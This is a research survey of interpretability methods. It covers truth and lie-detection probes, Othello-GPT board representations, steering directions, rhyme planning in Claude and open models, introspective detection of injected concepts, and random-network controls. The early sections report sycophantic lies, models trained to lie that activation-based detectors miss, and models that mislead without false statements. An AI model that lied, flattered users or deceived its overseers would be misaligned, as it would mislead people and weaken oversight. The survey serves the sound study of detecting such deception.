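Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well such probes carry over to other kinds of falsehood. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even though training on a single kind does not find it.

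The result also depends on the model's stage of training. Probes for factual truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama 70B, before chat training, and 0.62 in the chat version. A finding about a base model may therefore not hold for the chat model built from it.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, retested eight published probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. When they scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it, most of the probes reached between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer then followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers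 after the same character prompt.

A further test separated truth from obedience. It asked, for example, for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and offered "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
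| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe, including orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Scores near zero on the obedience test mean that the older probes almost always preferred the wrong answer that followed the instruction. The probe in the third row shows that reproducing a probe's results doesn't establish that it works in other settings. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced this probe in 2025, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced their results on the same model to check its own code. The probe still scores below chance when true and false answers share a prompt.

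The new probe's perfect score on obedience was expected, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to break that link. Its 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, because its training data included none of them. It also scored at least 0.90 on the characters in two newer models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, where the older probes often failed more badly than in Llama. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests but only 0.17 on the characters with a shared prompt, and nobody has explained why.

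All these tests use lies induced by a prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also trained 13 models to lie, after checking the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held the relevant beliefs. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but every detector based on activations performed much worse when the lying came from training. Cooney and colleagues point out that earlier tests of this kind are hard to interpret because the models may never have held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead without stating anything false, which even a perfect lie detector would miss.

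### The Othello board

Truth is hard to define, and a model's beliefs are even harder to verify. A board game avoids both problems because the rules determine the state of every square. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from randomly generated games. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

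Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, while nonlinear probes were wrong on less than 2%. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on that board. They concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

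The intervention was good evidence that the network uses the information. But the probe had to be nonlinear, and a probe that flexible might itself compute part of the board from simpler information about past moves, which is the kind of doubt Hewitt and Liang had raised.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reanalysed the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes classified more than 99% of squares correctly.

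A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then

*c* = *m* × *t*

with +1 for black and −1 for white. If the activations contain *m* and *t* along separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them but not their product. The black cases are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), the white cases are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and no straight line separates the two groups. A nonlinear probe can learn to multiply. The original probe was therefore accurate partly because it converted the network's description into the one the researchers had asked for.

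The reanalysis strengthened the finding, because a linear probe is much less able than a nonlinear one to compute the board on its own. It also simplified the intervention, since adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square changed the predicted moves about as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate procedure. But the finding itself changed, because the representation turned out to be linear and to track whose disc is on each square rather than the disc's colour.

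Similar results from other networks support the general claim that networks trained on moves represent the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network on records of human chess games and found that linear probes could read the board with about 99% accuracy. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report that all seven learned the layout of the board.

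### Equal accuracy, different directions

In Othello-GPT, the direction that read a square also worked for changing it. This is not guaranteed. Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with a simpler method that takes the average activation for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones. On Spanish vocabulary the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. The researchers then added each direction to the activations for false statements in LLaMA-2-13B. This closed the following shares of the gap between false and true statements:

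| Training statements | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues later rebuilt the 0.85 result with their own software. In the 70-billion-parameter model the two methods were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.58 for cities. The last row is a reason for caution about using steering as evidence. The direction in that row came from text with no factual content and classified truth poorly, yet it steered almost as well as the direction from cities. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so pushing the model towards "likely" may have been enough to produce the effect.

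A two-dimensional example shows how equally accurate probes can differ. Suppose a statement has truth value *y*, which is +1 or −1, and some unrelated property *z* between −1 and 1, such as how formal it is. The model represents truth along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1), so the activations are

*h* = *y*(1, 0) + *z*(1, 1) = (*y* + *z*, *z*)

If the formality *z* averages zero for both true and false statements, the difference of averages points along (1, 0). A probe along this direction computes *y* + *z*, which has the right sign for every statement with *z* strictly between −1 and 1. Logistic regression tends toward the direction (1, −1), which cancels the formality because (*y* + *z*) − *z* = *y*. Both probes classify these statements perfectly, but their cosine similarity is only 0.71.

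The two directions have different effects when used for steering. Adding (1, 0) raises the truth value by 1 and leaves formality unchanged. Adding (1, −1) raises the truth value by 2 and lowers formality by 1, since (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1). The better a probe cancels other properties, the more adding its direction to the model may disturb them.

Probes can also differ in ways that have no effect on classification at all. The activations that Ying and colleagues studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary substantially along fewer than 100. Suppose two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the second coordinate is always zero. They give identical answers, although their cosine similarity is −0.8. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by *Σ*, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

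cos_*Σ*(*w*, *v*) = *w*ᵀ*Σv* / √(*w*ᵀ*Σw* × *v*ᵀ*Σv*)

For the two probes in the example, this gives 1. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. A low cosine between two truth probes is therefore weak evidence that they detect different things. But when a researcher adds the probes' directions to the activations, the parts of those directions that don't affect classification can still affect the model.

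Ying and colleagues found that the direction that best detected true statements was not the best one for steering the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average. The general direction, which classified all kinds of statements well, lowered the odds by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones that a probe can detect but the model does not use.

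## Two results first reported on Claude: planned rhymes and detection of injected concepts

Othello-GPT is small and public, so other teams could reanalyse the same network. Outside researchers cannot do this with Anthropic's Claude models because they cannot record or change the activations. Two well-known interpretability findings are that Claude picks a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, and that it can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into its activations. Other teams can look for these effects only in open models, so a null result may just reflect a difference between models.

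### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

The rhyme finding comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Its neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often has several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the blocks of neurons. In each layer *k*, the transcoder reads the residual stream and calculates a sparse list of feature activities *z*(*k*). It then approximates the output of the block in layer *m* as

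*ŷ*(*m*) = *D*(1, *m*) *z*(1) + *D*(2, *m*) *z*(2) + … + *D*(*m*, *m*) *z*(*m*)

where *D*(*k*, *m*) contains the directions that features in layer *k* write to layer *m*. An ordinary transcoder has only the last term. With the other terms, one feature can stand for a signal that the model carries through many layers, which keeps the description short.

When the researchers replace the blocks of neurons with the transcoder, they get what the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls a replacement model. Its activations differ somewhat from the real model's, so for each prompt they add "error nodes" that make up the difference. They also copy the real model's attention patterns for that prompt. With the error nodes and attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, error nodes and earlier features. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 contributes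 1 to another feature if the connection between them has a strength of 0.5.

An attribution graph shows features as nodes and these contributions as edges. The researchers remove weak edges and group similar features by hand. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, then to features that promote "Austin". A second path went directly from Dallas to Austin.

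The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the features' contributions inside Claude. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, Claude answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The graphs also don't show why attention heads attend where they do. Connections that skip layers add another risk. In a small artificial network with a known circuit, a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of steps with several one-step shortcuts that give the same output.

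### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Claude was asked to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced "rabbit" back to the line-break token before the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these led to the final choice. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to compose the line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end.

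The researchers then suppressed the features for both words and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token position at a time. This changed the final word's probability only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

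Most of this evidence concerns a single couplet. In a broader test, the researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the next line with that word in 70% of cases. Such a feature can therefore determine a word several tokens later, but the test did not measure how often Claude relies on these features when nobody intervenes. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because Claude does not always plan.

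### Planning in the Qwen3 models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used ordinary transcoders to look for planning in five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. In the paper, a model counts as planning only if a representation of the planned word causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write words that lead up to it (backward planning).

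Their simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an" only if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Features for the planned noun were active before the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made it more likely in cases where a model had failed to choose it. The increase also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often got "an" wrong, so they already had part of the mechanism.

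The evidence for planning was weaker in couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and injected those for another sound, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words a model wrote under steering led to the new rhyme no better than the words it had written without steering. The circuits suggest that this is because the model composes most of the line with little planning. Near the end, features for "end of a line of poetry" become active and direct attention back to the first line, where the rhyme is stored. In a few circuits, the model did plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

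Planning therefore increased with scale in Qwen3, but for couplets it was mostly forward planning, with little of the backward planning that made the Claude example striking.

### Three claims tested on small models

Éric Jacopin made the most detailed attempt to repeat the steering experiment. *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) splits the Claude result into three claims:

- **Position:** steering changes the rhyme at only one token position.
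- **Site:** that position is the line break, several words before the rhyme.
- **Plan:** features for the planned word are active at the line break before the model writes the line.

The position claim could also be true of a model that improvises its rhymes, because steering just before the rhyme directly changes the scores for the next word. The evidence for planning comes from the site and the plan.

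Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and open cross-layer transcoders. Because no software for attribution graphs supported these transcoders on a consumer graphics card, Jacopin found features by checking which words their output directions promote. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and injected a feature for another word, at every position and at eight strengths.

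In all seven settings, exactly one position had an effect. It was the last token of the prompt in six settings and the token before it in the seventh, so it was always next to the rhyme word and never at a line break. In a wider analysis of 444 pairs of a prompt and a replacement rhyme, 247 had a detectable effect, always at the last token. Random directions also had their largest effect there, though it was much smaller, so we can learn little about rhyming from the location.

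The size of the effect varied enormously. These are the probabilities of the injected word at the best strength and position:

| Model | Transcoder features | Rhyme | Best strength | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 in total | -out | 25 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 | 9,974,880-fold |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 in total | -ee | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 | 806,260-fold |
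| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 25 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 33,860-fold |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 157-fold |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 16-fold |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 10 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4-fold |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8-fold |

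The injected word became likely enough to change the generated text only in Gemma and Llama. The increases in its probability span six orders of magnitude, which Jacopin attributes to the transcoder rather than the model. The two -ation results for Qwen3 0.6B support this, since they share a model and a target word but differ about 6,000-fold. The rest of the range is harder to attribute, because Gemma and Llama had different transcoders from Qwen3. The choice of feature also matters. With the 16,000-feature transcoder, a different feature for the same rhyme produced only a 3.5-fold increase.

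### Letting the model write the whole line

The poems in these tests stopped right before the rhyming word, so the model had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut them at the line break before the last line, steered the model at that point, and let it write the whole line. There were 36 runs across four settings, and each run produced 60 lines for each of four conditions, for a total of 8,640 lines.

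Steering strongly affected the next word. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" opened 703 of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends on the poem's original rhyme. The number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but many of those lines repeated the injected word or began with it and ended on a rhyme for it. Among lines where the injected word did not appear before the final word, the count fell from 20 to 4.

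These experiments could have missed a plan stored in features that Jacopin's search did not find. An activation-patching test on Gemma 2 2B avoided this problem by using no features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. The patch replaced the residual stream at the following line break, in every layer, with the one from the partner poem. The partner's rhyme then appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. A difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, and the experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

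### Why the plan was "not recovered" rather than "refuted"

An earlier version of Jacopin's paper concluded that these models improvise their rhymes. The revised version, written after reviewers objected, says only that the experiments did not recover the site or the plan. The weaker wording is right, because none of the experiments involved Claude and they differed from the original in important ways. Anthropic's researchers had used attribution graphs to find features that were active at the line break. Jacopin's features were inactive at the position where steering worked, so "suppressing" them added a new direction instead of removing an existing signal. The patching test avoids that problem, but it covers one small model that kept to the poem's rhyme in only about 30% of lines.

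Larger open models provide a reason to expect a null result at this scale. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, patched activations in 14 models from three families. One of their poems began "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and its partner ended in "fear" instead. They inserted the partner's activations in all layers, either at the rhyme word or at the line break, and counted how often the new line took the partner's rhyme:

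| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only model in which the line break mattered. Patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme up to about layer 30 of its 62 layers, and after that patching the line break changed it. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching only their contribution changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% for the whole residual stream at the best single layer. The experiment used five pairs of poems, so the 63% has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. But when Ma and Rui steered with average directions from many more poems, they found the same difference between the three largest models.

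They also trained linear probes to predict the upcoming rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did better than probes at the next token, even though Qwen3 and Llama did not use the information there. Probes alone would therefore have suggested that all three families plan at the line break.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar result in *What's the Plan?*. They steered 23 open models using the average difference between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. Steering at the rhyme word worked in all of them, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 2 2B, the model Jacopin studied, is in the same family as the 9B model, which suggests that the line break becomes important somewhere between those sizes. Size alone isn't enough, though, since Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use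 the line break.

Maar and colleagues nevertheless call planning universal, partly because they define it more broadly. Changing the activations at the rhyme word may only change what the model retrieves from that word at the end of the next line, as in Hanna and Ameisen's circuits. The words between the two rhyme words provide stronger evidence. After a line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete what remained. In every model, such completions produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had led up to it.

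Hanna and Ameisen found little of this in Qwen3, but they ran a different test. They left the first line in place and kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model chose the last word, so the model could find the rhyme from the first line whatever the words in between. Neither test shows how far ahead the model planned, since a set phrase such as "sun and rain" makes the rhyme predictable only a word or two before it.

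Two teams used patching and steering and found that Gemma 3 27B represents the upcoming rhyme at the line break. Their interventions changed the sound of the line's ending, whereas the Claude finding concerns features for particular words. Only Anthropic has checked whether Claude 3.5 Haiku has those features.

### Details missing from the original

Even with access to Claude, another team would have to guess the steering strengths, which Lindsey and colleagues do not report. Jacopin's best strength ranged from 1 to 25, so a team that tried only one value could easily miss an effect. According to *Planning or Improvisation?*, Lindsey and colleagues also leave out the injected word's probability before steering, and their figures are interactive charts without tables of values. The initial probability matters because a word can become 33,860 times more likely and still have a probability below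 1%.

Small software errors can also create a finding. Jacopin's earlier code read the activations just after a block of neurons instead of just before it, and showed three rhyme features as active at the last token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. At the correct point, all three were exactly zero. Jacopin found the mistake by checking whether the transcoder could reconstruct the block's output from each set of activations.

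### Detecting an injected concept

The other Claude finding concerns a model's reports about its own activations. A model asked what is happening inside it may give an answer that is only plausible, so Lindsey (2026) changed the activations in a known way and checked whether the model's reports matched, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published online in late 2025).

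The experiment starts with a direction that represents a concept, such as bread. The researcher adds it to the residual stream at one layer and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. A strict success has to meet four criteria:

- the model says that it detects something;
- it names the right concept;
- it does so immediately;
- its answer is coherent.

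The timing matters because an injected concept also tends to appear in the model's text. A model that has already begun to write about bread could infer the concept from its own words without access to its activations. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four criteria in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Other versions of Claude did worse, and models without chat training showed no net ability. Lindsey describes the capacity as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

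An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, and found no strict successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. At low injection strengths, Llama wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept, while at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. Claude Opus can name the concept and stay coherent at strengths in between. The researcher found no such range in Llama, even after a finer search around the crossover and a search over other layers.

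The 400 trials are less decisive than the total might suggest, because they were split across five strengths, two concepts ("love" and writing in capitals) and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials for each combination. If Llama's true success rate at its best combination were 20%, all 20 trials would fail only about 1% of the time. But Claude's 20% is an average over many concepts, and these two may be hard for Llama. The researcher also ran the model compressed to 8-bit numbers, which could have disturbed its activations. The result is good evidence that not every large chat model can pass Lindsey's strict test, but it does not show that Llama detects nothing.

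### Noticing something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) also repeated the experiment on large open models but analysed detection and identification separately. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably say what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". They needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept, and wrong guesses came earlier than right ones.

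This pattern suggests that a model can have a general signal that its activations are unusual without being able to identify the concept. The result of a test therefore depends heavily on whether the model must name the concept. For example, if a test uses 50 concepts equally often, including "apple", a model that detects half of all injections and always guesses "apple" succeeds in 50% of trials when detection is enough and in 1% when it must also name the concept. If the only concepts are "love" and capitals, the same model scores zero on the stricter criterion, as would a model that detects nothing.

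A more lenient criterion needs its own control, because a disturbed model might say "yes" to any question. Some researchers measure how much the injection raises the score of "yes" instead of relying on the written answer. This can reveal a signal that never reaches the text, but it is especially vulnerable to a general tendency to agree. Measuring false alarms on trials without an injection does not fully address the problem, since the injection itself may cause the tendency. A better control would inject the same concept and ask an unrelated question to which the answer is "no".

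*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues), another 2026 study of open models, found that detection was robust across many prompts, with a moderate success rate and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model answered in the assistant persona it learned from chat training, which suggests that this training produces most of the ability. Removing the model's refusal direction substantially improved detection. Training may therefore discourage a model from reporting a signal it could use, so a null result based on written answers could underestimate what the model detects.

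Lindsey and Ameisen co-wrote the study, so it is not fully independent of the original. But Lederman and Mahowald also found that open models can detect injections. Results beyond Claude therefore support the claim that models can sometimes tell that researchers have disturbed their activations, but there is much less support for the stronger claim that models can also identify the inserted concept.

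### What open tools have reproduced

The rhyme study's method is easier to check than its findings about Claude. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public library that builds attribution graphs for open models. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and the company Goodfire built its own version. That August, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues summarised the results in a joint review with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

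The clearest match was the question about Dallas. In Gemma 2 2B's graph, as in Claude's, "Texas" features led to features that promote "Austin", and there was also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The graphs agreed even though Gemma 2 2B is a much weaker model and had ordinary transcoders instead of a cross-layer one. The open versions generally produced sensible graphs, but with missing pieces and features that nobody could interpret. Error nodes often accounted for so much that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

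The review also describes conflicting findings about how models add. Other researchers had found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much as the small networks do in modular addition. Attribution graphs instead show features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not its geometric arrangement, so they can break a smooth curve into many separate features.

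Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on the Greater-Than task, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied this task in GPT-2 small and found neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, built a graph for this one prompt, and measured how the most influential features behaved for about 100 starting years.

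The strongest features promoted larger numbers, but they did not simply reproduce the earlier mechanism. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. Some seemed to track whether a number was odd or even, and promoted even years after an odd one, which does not help with the task.

Different selection methods may explain part of the difference. Hanna, Liu and Variengien chose neurons using many prompts, whereas Goodfire chose features from a single prompt about 1711, which favours features specific to years near 11. The joint review attributes the narrow features to the sparsity of transcoders. Building graphs for many starting years would help separate these explanations, because it should exclude features that matter only near 1711 and keep the general ones.

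## The same methods applied to networks with random weights

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal apparently predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which takes its title from this experiment, describes it as part of a wider re-examination of statistics in neuroscience.

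A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. Suppose there are 10,000 voxels, and a voxel counts as active if noise would produce such a strong signal only one time in 1,000. Noise alone will then make about ten voxels look active. The salmon analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons, which means making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest way to do this is to divide the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each voxel would have to pass a threshold of 0.05/10,000, or five in a million. With a proper correction, the salmon's apparent brain activity disappears.

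Rerunning the uncorrected analysis on the same scan would have produced the same active voxels every time. The error was obvious only because a dead fish has no emotions to judge. Interpretability researchers can create a similar situation by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and applying the same method. If the method produces an equally convincing explanation of the random network, its explanation of the trained network is not evidence of anything that network learned.

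### Reading sentiment from an untrained network

An early use of this control was on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's prediction. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that these maps can still look plausible after randomising the network's weights. Someone judging a map by eye could therefore accept it as an explanation even when the network no longer recognises anything.

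Probes have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

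The individual correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe's success has a different explanation, which is that even a random network gives different words different activations. If each word *w* has a random vector *r*_w, a sentence of *n* words has the average activation

*h* = (1/*n*) Σ *r*_w

and a linear probe with direction *θ* computes

*θ* · *h* = (1/*n*) Σ *θ* · *r*_w

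Training the probe amounts to giving each word a score, such as a low one for "awful" and a high one for "wonderful". Random layers scramble the word vectors but preserve many of the differences between them. The probe learns about sentiment from the labels, so the network only has to preserve information about which words are present.

Random guessing is therefore too weak a baseline. The researchers instead compared each probe with probes trained on *B* random networks and calculated

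*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is about 0.048. With the 100 they used, it is about 0.01.

On 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none could be statistically distinguished from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers could be distinguished from them. A third test predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. This time the researchers kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised only the layers that follow. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the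 network the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

These results are consistent with BERT's early layers containing information about parts of speech, because much of that information is already in the words and random layers preserve it. The margin over the control estimates how much information training added in a form the probe can extract. The choice of which weights to randomise determines what counts as added. Randomising all of them tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers contributed anything beyond them.

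### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAE features seem harder to explain away, because SAEs are trained without labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. Two others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and one of these two kept the learned embeddings. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same word produced a different input each time it occurred.

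A language model then wrote and scored explanations for 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions did relatively worse. This fits Anthropic's earlier finding that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

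*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token *t*. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers. In randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. One feature in an untrained model responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to explain and gets a high score, but it only detects a word. Only the trained models also had features that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to explain.

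It is reasonable to object that a random network should produce interpretable features, because its input has interpretable structure. A short calculation supports this. Suppose the input *x* combines a few active concepts from a long list *z*, so that *x* = *Dz*. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The concepts and their activity are unchanged, and only the dictionary is different. An SAE that recovers *z* from a random layer correctly describes what the layer passes on, but the network has not learned those concepts. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their main result. The kind of data also matters. In earlier work on chess that they cite, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, perhaps because useful chess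 concepts do not correspond to rare words.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained three restricted kinds of SAE, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. One had a fixed random dictionary, so it could learn when each feature was active but not its direction. Another had fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine when a feature is active. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each dictionary direction could move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

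In the headline figures, the restricted SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts such as which country a city is in.

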